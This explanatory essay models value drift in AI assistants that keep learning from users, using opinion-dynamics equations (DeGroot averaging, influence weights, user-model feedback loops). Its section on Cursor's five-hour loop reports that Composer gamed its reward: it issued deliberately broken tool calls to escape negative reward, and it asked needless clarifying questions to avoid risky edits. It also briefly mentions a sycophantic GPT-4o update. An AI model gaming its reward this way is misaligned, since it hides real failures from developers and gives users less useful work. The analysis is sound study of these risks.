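# Opinion dynamics models of value drift in AI assistants that keep learning from many users

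## What does it mean for an assistant's values to drift as it learns from users?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that a developer sets by training. Most of these models stop learning before their release. With a continually learning assistant, the developer keeps updating the weights, or a memory that the assistant's copies share, from its interactions with users. Value drift is a lasting change, not chosen by the developer, in such an assistant's position on a question of value, such as how bluntly to contradict a user. Opinion dynamics, a field between sociology and applied mathematics, studies how people's opinions change as they hear one another's. Its equations could help work out whether an assistant that learns from many users would settle at their average, split into camps or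 end up where a small group wants it.

Developers usually train a model on a large body of text, correct its behaviour with further training on examples and human ratings, then freeze the weights, test the model and release it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, points out that praising a released model has no effect on its weights, and treats this as a good thing. If every reaction changed the model, malicious users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training after enough updates.

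Users still influence models built this way, but only later. OpenAI further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Grok 4.5, released in 2026, learned partly from trillions of tokens (fragments of words) of data from the code editor Cursor, including users' interactions with its software, Cursor reports. But in the usual cycle, the developer has time to review the data and test the finished model before anyone depends on it. Learning after release shortens that time, in one case to a few hours.

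### Three routes from users to the assistant

Users can change an assistant's behaviour through new weights, through memory shared between copies, and through the context of a single conversation. New weights reach furthest because, once a developer trains the assistant on users' reactions and releases the new version, the change affects everyone who uses that version, including people who had no part in it.

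Shared memory can spread what an assistant learns without changing its weights. Copies of the assistant write notes to a common store and read them later, so a conclusion that one copy reached with one user can shape what another copy tells someone else. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay on agents that learn on the job, predicts that such stores will appear because it is inefficient for agents to learn separately. Its early example is a set of Claude Code agents (Anthropic's programming assistant) that work on one task from the same file of notes.

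The context of a conversation is the text the model can see when it answers. A persistent user can change the model's position within that context, but the effect ends with the conversation. Many assistants also keep notes about each user in a separate database, as Transformer describes for Claude. Those notes outlast the conversation but concern only that user. Influence can also spread through people: in cases recounted in the 2026 essay, chatbot personas got users to post prompts that call up the same persona elsewhere. Apart from this route, only new weights and shared memory carry one user's influence to others, so only they can cause the assistant as a whole to drift.

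How much harm either could do depends on whether the updates are bounded and whether people can read them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates unbounded when they can take the model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested before release. A bounded update scheme limits that distance, so the earlier test results still partly apply. If the assistant stores what it learns as plain text, a developer can read the file, filter what goes into it and delete an entry that looks wrong. Developers can usually detect a change spread across billions of weights only by its effects on behaviour, and nobody can confidently remove one lesson and keep the rest. Boundedness and readability both come in degrees. Text also has a drawback, according to the essay, because files are easy to copy and a persona stored in them can spread without anyone stealing the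 model's weights.

The essay expresses hope that companies will keep agents with unbounded, opaque updates away from the general public. But it adds that if open-source developers release such agents and the agents turn out to be much more capable, other companies will be under pressure to follow.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

The best-documented loop of this kind comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. The company first tried it on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. It trains Tab with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer assigns a numerical reward to each thing the model does and training makes high-reward behaviour more frequent. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects,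 and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so training favours showing a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users decided which suggestions to accept, but Cursor chose the rewards, which set the 25% threshold.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does more than Tab. It reads files, runs commands, edits code across a project and converses with the programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes one cycle of its training. Users work with the current checkpoint, the saved version of the model then in service. Software in the editor records how they respond, and Cursor distils billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust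 all the model's weights, then tests the new checkpoint to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users, whose responses are used in the next cycle.

The whole process takes about five hours, so several versions can ship in a day. Speed matters because feedback is most useful when it concerns the model being trained. Feedback on an older version raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a comparison between groups of users, the loop improved Composer 1.5 modestly: the agent's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%.

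Composer also learned two ways to game the reward from this loop. One involved tool calls, the short structured commands the model issues to act on a user's files. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer could avoid the negative reward by deliberately issuing a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Training reinforced this habit until Cursor began counting broken calls as failures.

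In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and without a change the share of interactions with an edit would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

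Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to expose in live use than in simulated training, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. In both cases, however, the reward failed to capture what users wanted. Users probably provide a weaker check on questions of value, since people have little reason to complain when a model flatters them, a problem that OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 made public. Composer's updates are also of the opaque kind. Cursor tests each checkpoint for regressions, but Jackson and colleagues describe no limit on how far a long run of checkpoints may move from the first.

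A later version, Composer 2.5, was in service in November 2026, when the tracker outages.live logged a fault in it (*Cursor*, 2026). Cursor does not seem to have said whether the five-hour cycle continues.

### Which other assistants learn this way

Shopify, which runs software for online shops, retrains the weights of an assistant that answers merchants' questions about their stores. Every day an automated pipeline picks out conversations that went badly, a panel of AI models works out how to repair them, and the repaired versions join the training data. The reward comes from an AI judge that Shopify calibrated against its own experts' scores. Merchants therefore influence which problems the model practises on, but the experts' scoring guide determines what counts as a good answer. Shopify trains on both old and new examples, partly to limit drift. It does not say whether it deploys each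 day's model.

The evidence is thinner for the large chat assistants. As far as the public record shows, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI do not update their weights continuously from live use, but take in user data through successive releases. Anthropic, for example, may train Claude on chats if users allow it, and on the feedback they send with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a retailer's blog post, relays Elon Musk's announcement that Grok, the assistant made by his company xAI, would improve weekly on the basis of use and feedback, but a weekly schedule does not by itself show that users' reactions change the weights. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, xAI said in a statement carried by CBS News that its millions of users helped it quickly identify where the model needed an update, which may mean only that staff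 read the complaints.

Continual learning may spread unevenly. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups built around some form of it. The article finds that memories and revised instructions are arriving first, because they are cheap and easy to reverse. Gradient Flow guesses that routine weight updates will take hold where volume is high and feedback is clear. Code gives clear feedback because it either compiles or fails. Questions of value have no such test, so a user's approval may be the only signal available.

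### Measuring a value position, and a rule for how it moves

A developer can detect drift by tracking the model's value position, which is where its answers to a fixed set of test prompts place it on one value question, on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure whether the model tells people unwelcome truths, for example, the developer writes 200 prompts in which a user clearly hopes for reassurance, and scores each answer from 0 (pure reassurance) to 1 (the plain truth). The average is the model's position. The prompts have to stay the same across versions, because changing them could shift the average even if the model hadn't changed. The position describes only the model's behaviour, not what it cares about, if anything.

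Value drift is a lasting change in an assistant's value position that the developer did not decide on. If OpenAI chose to make ChatGPT blunter, the change in its value position would not be drift. A model that one user has argued into a different view has not drifted either, because the next conversation starts afresh. Composer's growing preference for asking questions over making edits comes close to drift, if the choice between acting and asking counts as a question of value. Nobody at Cursor chose that preference, and it would have lasted if the monitoring had missed it.

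A single rule can describe how the position moves from one update to the next:

x(t+1) = (1 − η − κ) x(t) + η Σ w_i u_i(t) + κa

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x(t) | value position | where the model stands at update t |
| u_i(t) | user position | where user i stands on the same question at the same time |
| w_i | training weight | the share of the whole training signal that comes from user i; these shares sum to 1 |
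| η | update rate | how far one update moves the model towards the weighted mean of its users |
| a | anchor position | a fixed position towards which something in the update pulls the model |
| κ | anchor strength | how hard that pull is |

The sum Σ w_i u_i(t) runs over all users and gives their average position, weighted by each user's training weight (which is unrelated to the weights inside the model). The new position is a blend of the old position, the users' average and the anchor, and it stays between 0 and 1 as long as η and κ are not negative and add up to no more than 1. Subtracting x(t) from both sides gives the change in position, which is η times the signed distance from the model to the users' average plus κ times the signed distance from the model to the anchor. For example, if a model is at 0.50, its users average 0.70 and its anchor is at 0.40, with η = 0.10 and κ = 0.05,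 then the users move it up by 0.020, the anchor moves it down by 0.005, and the next version is at 0.515.

In a deployed system that updates every five hours, t rises by about 1,750 in a year, compared with a handful for a model that its developer replaces every few months. Training weights are probably very unequal in practice, because heavy users generate more data, unless the developer evens them out. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, and a version trained on one organisation alone would give everyone outside it a training weight of zero. An anchor is anything that pulls towards a fixed position, such as a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model or, as the 2026 essay suggests, some daily training on the character that the developer intended. Shopify's scoring guide arguably works as a strong anchor, since it stays the same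 while the conversations change.

Models of opinion change among people have the same structure. In the simplest, the DeGroot model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear. Other versions add people who never change their opinions, or who listen only to those who already roughly agree with them. A continually learning assistant resembles one more member of such a group, except that it hears from and talks to everyone. If the resemblance is close enough, decades of results about human groups apply to the assistant too.

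An assistant's values may not drift towards the average of its users' values. Composer began asking more clarifying questions because of a flaw in its reward, and users had not asked for the change. The averaging rule also depends on users' reactions conveying their positions fairly accurately, but a click on one answer is weak evidence of what someone values. Finally, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores best, which may differ from the average of what people want.

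Some changes in an assistant's values may not come from any user's position. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares an agent that learns the wrong lesson from its tasks to people rewarded for billable hours, who can become less honest about their time. It also describes value systematization, AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as a person might move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. The rule models neither process. It covers only the drift that comes through users' reactions, and experiments are needed to test how well it does so.

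## Where does the model end up if it simply averages its users?

A model that averages its users and has nothing to anchor it ends up at their weighted mean, wherever it started. This result comes from the DeGroot model, which shows how people with different probability distributions for an unknown quantity can reach a common one by repeated averaging (DeGroot, 1974). The method also works when each opinion is a single number, such as a value position.

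### Repeated averaging in a group

The model uses a table of weights, or matrix, with one row for each person. A person's row lists how much weight they give to each person's opinion, including their own, and every row sums to 1. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of all the opinions, using the weights in their row. If p(t) is the list of opinions at round t and T is the matrix, then p(t+1) = T p(t). The weights never change, so the opinions after t rounds are the starting opinions multiplied t times by T.

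In *The DeGroot Learning Model*, an MIT course lecture, Wolitzky (2022) works through an example with three people, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo.

| | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Suppose Ana starts at 1 and Ben and Cleo start at 0. After one round Ana is at 1/3, Ben is at 1/2, and Cleo, who doesn't listen to Ana, is still at 0. In the second round Ana averages 1/3, 1/2 and 0 to get 5/18, Ben moves to 5/12, and Cleo moves to 1/8 because Ben has now passed on some of Ana's opinion. By the fourth round Ana is at 0.273, Ben at 0.310 and Cleo at 0.235, and the gap between the highest and the lowest is roughly halving each round. All three converge to 3/11, or about 0.273.

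There is a way to find that number without running the rounds. Look for three weights, summing to 1, that make the weighted mean of the group's opinions the same after a round as before it. If this mean never changes, then its value at the end, when everyone agrees, must equal its value at the start. The weights must satisfy s = sT, which makes s a left eigenvector of the matrix: a row of numbers that comes out unchanged when multiplied by T. Here the equations are

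s_Ana = (1/3) s_Ana + (1/2) s_Ben

s_Ben = (1/3) s_Ana + (1/2) s_Ben + (1/4) s_Cleo

s_Cleo = (1/3) s_Ana + (3/4) s_Cleo

and the solution is 3/11 for Ana, 4/11 for Ben and 4/11 for Cleo. Only Ana started at 1, so the consensus is 3/11.

These weights measure each person's influence on the final opinion. Cleo has more influence than Ana, although Ana is the only other person who listens to her. Cleo gives three quarters of the weight to her own opinion, so it changes slowly and keeps drawing Ana's opinion toward it. Wolitzky notes that influence is equal only when the columns of the matrix also sum to 1, meaning everyone receives as much total weight as they give.

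A group is sure to reach consensus if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through other people, and opinions don't cycle. Two people who start with different opinions and listen only to themselves, for instance, never agree. In another of Wolitzky's examples, one person listens only to two others, who listen only to that person. If the first person starts at 1 and the other two at 0, they swap opinions every round forever. When everyone can influence everyone else, opinions won't cycle if at least one person gives some weight to their own opinion.

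### A model at the centre of its users

A continually learning assistant with many users resembles a star, with the model at the centre and a user at the end of each spoke. Suppose for now that the users' positions stay fixed, so that the model learns from them but they learn nothing from it. With the anchor strength κ at zero, the update rule becomes

x(t+1) = (1 − η) x(t) + η ū, where ū = Σ w_i u_i

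is the users' weighted mean. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, use the same equation for an AI system that retrains on a population's beliefs, although the people in their model also move towards the AI.

The star fails the condition that everyone can influence everyone, because nobody can influence a user. The users therefore never agree with one another, but the model still settles. Subtracting ū from both sides shows that each update multiplies the model's distance from ū by 1 − η, so after t updates

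x(t) = ū + (1 − η)^t (x(0) − ū).

The starting position x(0) appears only in the last term, which shrinks to zero. The table shows two models with very different starting positions and the same users, whose positions have a weighted mean of 0.60. The update rate η is 0.10.

| Updates | Model that started at 0.90 | Model that started at 0.20 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.705 | 0.461 | 0.244 |
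| 20 | 0.636 | 0.551 | 0.085 |
| 50 | 0.602 | 0.598 | 0.004 |

After 50 updates, a developer could hardly tell from the models' answers which was which.

The update rate η affects only how quickly the model approaches ū. The distance to ū halves when (1 − η)^t = 1/2, which gives t = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − η)), or about 0.69/η when η is small. With η = 0.01, the half-life is 69 updates. That takes about two weeks if the model updates every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did, and 17 years if it updates every three months. After ten half-lives, less than 0.1% of the original distance remains. These times are only illustrations, because no company seems to have published an update rate for a question of value.

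Slow drift of this kind would be easy to miss. With η = 0.01, a model that is 0.30 away from its users moves by only 0.003 in the first update. Comparing each version with the previous one would probably never reveal a change that small, but comparing it with the original release eventually would show the drift.

The model forgets its starting point even if its users keep changing. *Social Learning in a Changing World* (Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz, 2017) studies a group that tries to track a randomly moving quantity, such as a price. In one of the paper's models, each member combines a new measurement with the neighbours' previous estimates in fixed proportions. As long as everyone gives the new measurement some weight, the size and pattern of the group's errors settle into a steady state that doesn't depend on the starting estimates. In the star, if the users' mean moves steadily in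 one direction, the model follows about 1/η updates behind. At η = 0.01 and five hours per update, the lag is about three weeks.

A shrinking update rate can preserve part of the model's starting position. Wolitzky describes a variant in which people give less and less weight to others over time. If the update rate η starts at 0.10 and halves after every update, the model permanently keeps about 81% of its original distance from the users' mean. But by the tenth update η is below 0.0002, so the model has practically stopped learning.

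### Weight follows the amount of feedback

The model approaches an average of its users, weighted by how much feedback each one gives. If the developer pools all interactions and treats them alike, someone who generates 2% of them has a training weight of 2%, however many users the product has. Acemoglu and colleagues list other reasons why weights may be unequal: some groups are more visible online or attract more engagement, and a platform may reweight groups deliberately.

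Use of AI coding tools is very uneven. Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption*, a report on Cursor's own data, shows that the most active 10% of users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. Gergely reports in *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor* that the median user generates about 700 lines of code a week with Cursor, and the user at the 90th percentile about 9,000. Users in the top 1% generate 30,000 to 40,000. Use in office work seems less uneven, though the measure is different. In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), workers at the 95th percentile send six times as many messages as the median employee.

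To see what this could do to a value position, take the question of how readily a coding agent should act without asking first, where 0 means that it always asks and 1 that it never does. Suppose the heaviest tenth of users average 0.80, everyone else averages 0.50, and training weights follow Cursor's token shares, rounded to two-thirds and one-third. The model then converges to

(2/3 × 0.80) + (1/3 × 0.50) = 0.70.

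If each person counted equally, the model would converge to 0.53. But the average heavy user has 18 times the weight of the average user in the other group, so the model ends up much closer to the 10% who are heavy users than to the other 90%.

The two results differ by 0.17, which is the heavy users' excess share of the signal (67% minus 10%) multiplied by the distance between the two groups' average positions (0.30). If both groups had the same average position, the model would end up there however unequal their use.

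Nobody appears to have measured whether heavy and light users of these tools differ in their values, but the two groups do work differently. Hollick found that 86.6% of the most engaged users had started a new agent chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles. People who supervise several agents at once may well have less patience for clarifying questions.

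Token counts are only a rough guide to training weights. They cover every model used in Cursor, not just Composer, and Gergely notes that 90% of the tokens are input, mostly code and documentation. A long session can use millions of tokens and produce a single useful reaction. Cursor may also even out its data before training.

According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, the share of ChatGPT's tokens that comes from a small group of power users is unknown. Ratings are also hard to trace to individual users. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analyses votes in which people chose between two models' answers. The data do not identify the voters, so for simplicity the paper treats each vote as a separate user, though one person may have voted many times. A developer who trains on pooled, anonymous ratings does much the same, and so gives the most weight to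 the users who rate most often.

### When does a crowd average its way to the truth?

One reason to accept a model that follows its users might be that a large crowd is often right when its members are not. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) showed when this holds for groups that average their opinions as DeGroot described. They assume the question has a true answer and each person starts with a noisy estimate of it. The estimates are right on average, their errors are independent, and nobody's estimate is close to perfect. The group's consensus then approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero.

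Independent errors cancel only if no single error keeps a large weight. Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.20 and one account supplies 20% of a model's training signal. That account's error alone gives the model's position a standard deviation of 0.04, whether there are a thousand other users or a billion. If the largest weight becomes tiny, the combined error of all users becomes tiny too.

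A small group can do the same damage if everyone pays it some attention, and its influence may be hard to see. Golub and Jackson describe a line of people in which each listens mostly to the person ahead. The person at the front can have more influence than all the others combined, although hardly anyone listens to them directly.

They also show that how quickly a group reaches agreement need not be related to how accurate it is. If all the members copy one person, they agree immediately but are only as accurate as that person. If they instead put most of their weight on their own opinions and divide the rest evenly, they agree slowly, but the group becomes accurate if it is large enough. Likewise, in the star network, η sets the speed and the training weights determine how well users' errors cancel, so slower updates would not correct for bad weights.

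Use as uneven as Cursor's does little to prevent this cancelling. If users in the top tenth all shared one weight and the other users all shared another, a million users would cancel random errors about as well as 219,000 equally weighted ones. This effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. The real number is lower, because use is also uneven within the top tenth, but it is probably still large. Heavy users distort the result mainly when they differ systematically from everyone else, as in the example of the agent that asks too little. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that everyone's estimate is right on average.

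These assumptions are hard to defend for questions of value. Users' errors are unlikely to be independent, because people share cultures, professions and sources of news. If the errors of every pair of users have a correlation of just 0.10, and individual errors again have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard deviation of the equally weighted mean's error never falls below about 0.06, however many users there are. Users may also share a bias. For example, if they rate reassuring answers more highly than they would on reflection, averaging over more users does not reduce that bias.

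The assumption that a true answer exists is the most doubtful. How often an agent should interrupt, for example, depends partly on who is using it. A user at 0.20 and another at 0.80 may both be right about what suits them, and a model at 0.50 may suit neither. Some philosophers hold that moral questions do have true answers, but users' errors would still have to be independent and unbiased for the crowd to find them. Frongillo and colleagues study a setting where the right answer changes over time, and prove that groups using fixed weights never reach the best achievable accuracy there, however large they grow.

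Even when a question has no true answer, a developer could ask whether the model represents its users fairly. Acemoglu and colleagues judge a consensus by its "learning gap", which is its distance from the simple average of everyone's initial information. They choose that average because everyone in their model is equally well informed. For a question of value, the reason to use the average would have to be that each person's preference deserves equal weight. By that standard, the coding agent in the example is off by 0.17. A heavy user could object that people who spend all day with the agent have more at stake in how it behaves.

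## What changes when users also learn from the model?

A model that learns from users with fixed positions eventually retains nothing of its starting position. If the users also learn from the model, its starting position has a lasting effect, because the users adopt part of it.

Suppose that in each round, meaning one update of the model, every user moves a fraction β of the way towards the model. This fraction is the user influence rate. The two rules are

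x(t+1) = (1 − η) x(t) + η ū(t)

u_i(t+1) = (1 − β) u_i(t) + β x(t)

where ū = Σ w_i u_i is the users' weighted mean, as before. Averaging the second rule over all users gives ū(t+1) = (1 − β) ū(t) + β x(t). So in one round the model moves by η(ū − x) and the users' mean moves by β(x − ū). Multiply the model's move by β and the users' move by η, and the two products cancel. The quantity

βx(t) + ηū(t)

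therefore has the same value in every round. Once the model and the users' mean have reached a common position c, it equals (β + η)c, which gives

c = (βx(0) + ηū(0)) / (β + η).

If a model starts at 0.90, its users start at an average of 0.30, η = 0.10 and β = 0.02, the consensus is (0.018 + 0.030) / 0.12 = 0.40. This is a weighted average in which the model's starting value has weight β/(β + η), or one sixth, and the users' starting mean has weight five sixths.

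| Update | Model | Users' mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.539 | 0.372 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0.439 | 0.392 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 0.401 | 0.400 | 0.001 |

After 50 updates, the model and its users agree almost perfectly, partly because the users have moved 0.10 toward the model. A developer who compared only their current positions might conclude that the model had learned the users' values. Only a record of the users' positions from before they used the assistant would show that they had moved. Slower updating would preserve more of the model's original position (halving η raises its share from one sixth to two sevenths), but it would do so by moving the users further.

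The loop also reduces the differences between users. The gap between the model and the users' mean shrinks by 12% per update, so it halves in five or six updates. The difference between any two users shrinks by only 2% per update and takes 34 updates to halve. Two users who started 0.40 apart are still 0.15 apart after 50 updates, when the model has practically stopped moving, and they keep converging. A developer who tracked only the model's position would miss this slower change.

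People differ in how easily an assistant moves them. If user i moves at a personal rate β_i, then x + η Σ (w_i/β_i) u_i stays constant, so each user's influence on the consensus is proportional to w_i/β_i. Someone half as easy to move has twice the influence for the same amount of feedback, and users who never move are the extreme case. Suppose half the training weight comes from users at 0.20 who move at a rate of 0.04 per round, and half from users at 0.80 who move at 0.01. With η = 0.10, a model that starts at 0.50, the users' mean, ends at 0.66.

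### How long the starting value lasts

The result depends on users having no other source for their opinions. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study the same loop for writing style, where a shared model retrains on text from authors who have picked up some of its habits. In one version, each author also has a fixed preference. Applied to value positions, this means that user i moves towards a mixture (1 − f_i) b_i + f_i x(t), where b_i is the user's own preferred position and f_i measures how far the user conforms to the model. The model then settles at

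x* = Σ w_i (1 − f_i) b_i / Σ w_i (1 − f_i),

which is an average of the users' preferences, with extra weight on those who conform least. The model's starting position doesn't appear. If everyone conforms equally, the model ends at the plain weighted mean of the preferences, however strong the conformity is. In the example above, that would be 0.30 instead of 0.40.

But the model may take a long time to reach 0.30. With β kept at 0.02 and a pull of just 0.001 a round towards each user's own preference, it still drops to about 0.40 within a few dozen updates. It then takes about 830 updates to cover half of the remaining distance to 0.30, which is nearly six months at five hours per update. So the simple formula works well for the first weeks but not for the long run. A steady arrival of new users who haven't yet talked to the assistant would have much the same effect as this pull.

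Users still differ in this version too, but perhaps not by much. Each user ends at (1 − f_i) b_i + f_i x*, so under equal conformity the differences between users shrink to a fraction 1 − f of the differences between their preferences. In the example f is about 95%, so about 5% of the differences remain. The model has returned to the average of its users' original preferences, but the users have become nearly alike.

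### Users who also talk to each other

Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI system to a DeGroot group whose members go on listening to one another. The AI updates as before, while each person now follows the rule

u_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) Σ_j T_ij u_j(t) + β_i x(t)

where T_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. Their AI has no values of its own at the outset, because its first output is the users' weighted mean. In a star with equally movable users, that would make the loop harmless: setting x(0) = ū(0) in the earlier formula gives c = ū(0). The distortions they find therefore come from who talks to whom, or from some people relying on the AI more than others.

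They derive the consensus exactly. Write w for the row of training weights, B for the diagonal matrix of the β_i, and I for the identity matrix. Then

c = (w + zT) u(0) / (1 + Σ z_i), with z = η w (I − (I − B)T)⁻¹.

z_i measures person i's influence, which we can interpret by tracing an opinion backwards from the AI. The AI took the opinion from person i with probability w_i. That person took it from the AI with probability β_i, and otherwise from someone they talk to, who is the next link in the chain. z_i is η times the expected number of times the chain passes through person i before it returns to the AI. People therefore gain influence if the AI trains on them, and also if the people it trains on listen to them. If nobody talks to anyone else, z_i reduces to ηw_i/β_i, as in the star.

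Most of Acemoglu and colleagues' results concern a population of two groups, or islands. The majority is r times as large as the minority, and a link between two members of the same group is h times as likely as a link across groups. With r = 2 and h = 5, a majority member gives 10/11 of their attention to their own group, and a minority member gives 5/7 to theirs. Without an AI, the majority has 22/29 (76%) of the influence on the consensus but only 67% of the people. Acemoglu and colleagues count that excess as a failure of learning and ask when an AI reduces it.

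When both groups rely on the AI equally, their formula rearranges into something simple:

majority's influence = (1 − m) M + m w,

where M is the majority's influence without the AI and w is now the majority's share of the training weight. The mixing share m is β(1 + k) / (η + β(1 + k)), with k = (η + β) r(h² − 1) / (hr² + h + 2r). If the groups mix freely, h is 1, k is zero and m is β/(β + η), the same share that the model's starting value had in the star. Segregation makes k larger and so gives the training weights more say.

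Training that favours the majority strongly enough always adds to the majority's excess influence. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this happens when w exceeds r²/(r² + 1), which is 80% for a majority twice the minority's size, and that the harm then grows with segregation. In the formula, M is always below this threshold, so mixing in a w above it always raises the result.

Training that favours the minority can help or harm. Cursor's heaviest users may be an example, since they are a tenth of users but account for about two-thirds of tokens. Suppose they form one island and everyone else the other, with training weights proportional to tokens, η = 0.10 and β = 0.02. The lighter users are 90% of users, so their influence should be 0.90.

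| Segregation h | Lighter users' influence without the AI | With the AI | Closer to 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.806 | no |
| 5 | 0.967 | 0.856 | yes |
| 20 | 0.983 | 0.852 | yes |
| 100 | 0.987 | 0.780 | no |

When the groups mix freely, the extra weight on heavy users introduces a bias because there is nothing to correct. It offsets the majority's advantage when the groups are moderately segregated, but overcorrects when they hardly talk to each other. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the majority has less than half the training weight and reliance on the AI is low enough.

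### Why speed matters

A developer rarely knows how segregated its users are or how much each group relies on the assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that improve on the no-AI outcome for every level of segregation in a given range and every combination of reliance in the two groups. Their main theorem is that a range of such weights exists only if η, the speed at which the AI updates, does not exceed a threshold. Their proof puts this threshold at 0.5 or lower. For a majority twice the minority's size and h between 5 and 50, their formulas put it at about 0.016. At η = 0.01, giving the majority anywhere from about 59% to 67% of the training weight would work in every case.

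They attribute the threshold to feedback from a fast AI, which picks up current beliefs that already overrepresent the majority and returns them to the population. But unequal reliance matters at least as much. If both groups rely on the AI equally, the majority's influence lies between M and w, so setting w to the majority's share of the population always brings its influence closer to that share, at any speed. The theorem depends on the extreme cases, where one group relies on the AI and the other hardly does. For example, with η = 0.5 and h = 50, if the majority almost ignores the AI, the AI helps only when the majority has less than 11% of the training weight. If the majority relies on it completely and the minority almost ignores it, the majority needs more than 91%. No single training weight meets both requirements.

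Acemoglu and colleagues show in an appendix that some helpful weights always exist when segregation and reliance are known, which makes the theorem less discouraging for a developer who can see who uses the product. The theorem also assumes that segregation can be severe, with a range of h that extends above 20 times r, but they describe this condition as sufficient for the proof, not necessary.

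Whether an update rate is fast or slow depends on how quickly people influence each other, because in each round of the opinion model people also average their opinions with their neighbours'. People probably don't revise their values that thoroughly every five hours. If one round takes a month, an assistant with η = 0.01 that updates every five hours moves about three quarters of the way to its users' opinions in that time, which is far above the threshold in the example.

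Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones, in a setting with two topics where each group has first-hand information about one topic. A local AI trains only on the informed group's beliefs about its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local AIs improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI, and that replacing them with one global AI worsens learning on at least one topic.

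In the second proof, the error on the majority's topic is the minority's share of influence, and vice versa. A global AI uses one set of weights for both topics, so its two errors sum to 1 whatever the weights are. The errors under local AIs sum to less than 1, so the global AI can't match them on both topics. This result depends a good deal on the assumption that each local AI trains only on people who know the subject. Still, it gives some support to making separate versions of an assistant for particular organisations.

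### Counting the same evidence twice

Averaging models don't represent how confident users are in their opinions. A user who hears their own opinion back from an assistant may become surer of it, even if the opinion itself doesn't change. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model this effect in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They use "lock-in" to mean a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

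In their model, N agents try to estimate an unknown number. Each agent takes a new noisy measurement every round and averages its measurements to get a private estimate. It then forms an aggregate belief by combining this estimate with the aggregate beliefs other agents report, weighting each by its stated precision. A trust matrix sets how much each agent discounts the precision that others state. An entry of 1 means using the stated precision in full, 0.1 means counting it at a tenth, and 0 means ignoring it.

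One of the N agents is an AI, and the other N − 1 are people who talk only to the AI. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source, although it partly repeats what they told it earlier. They therefore count their own evidence again, and the AI then learns from beliefs that give this evidence too much weight.

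Whether the inflation dies out depends on (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, the factor by which confidence is multiplied on each trip from people to the AI and back. The AI adds up the confidence of N − 1 people, each discounted by λ₁, and each person then adds the AI's total, discounted by λ₂. If the factor is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and everyone's belief converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while evidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to time. With N = 101, the factor exceeds 1 whenever λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed 0.1. If both are 0.2, recycled confidence quadruples every two rounds and grows about a millionfold in 20 rounds, when each person has only 20 measurements of their own, so new evidence hardly counts. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with the factor at 1.1, every run settled on a wrong value. At 0.9, the runs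 converged towards the right one.

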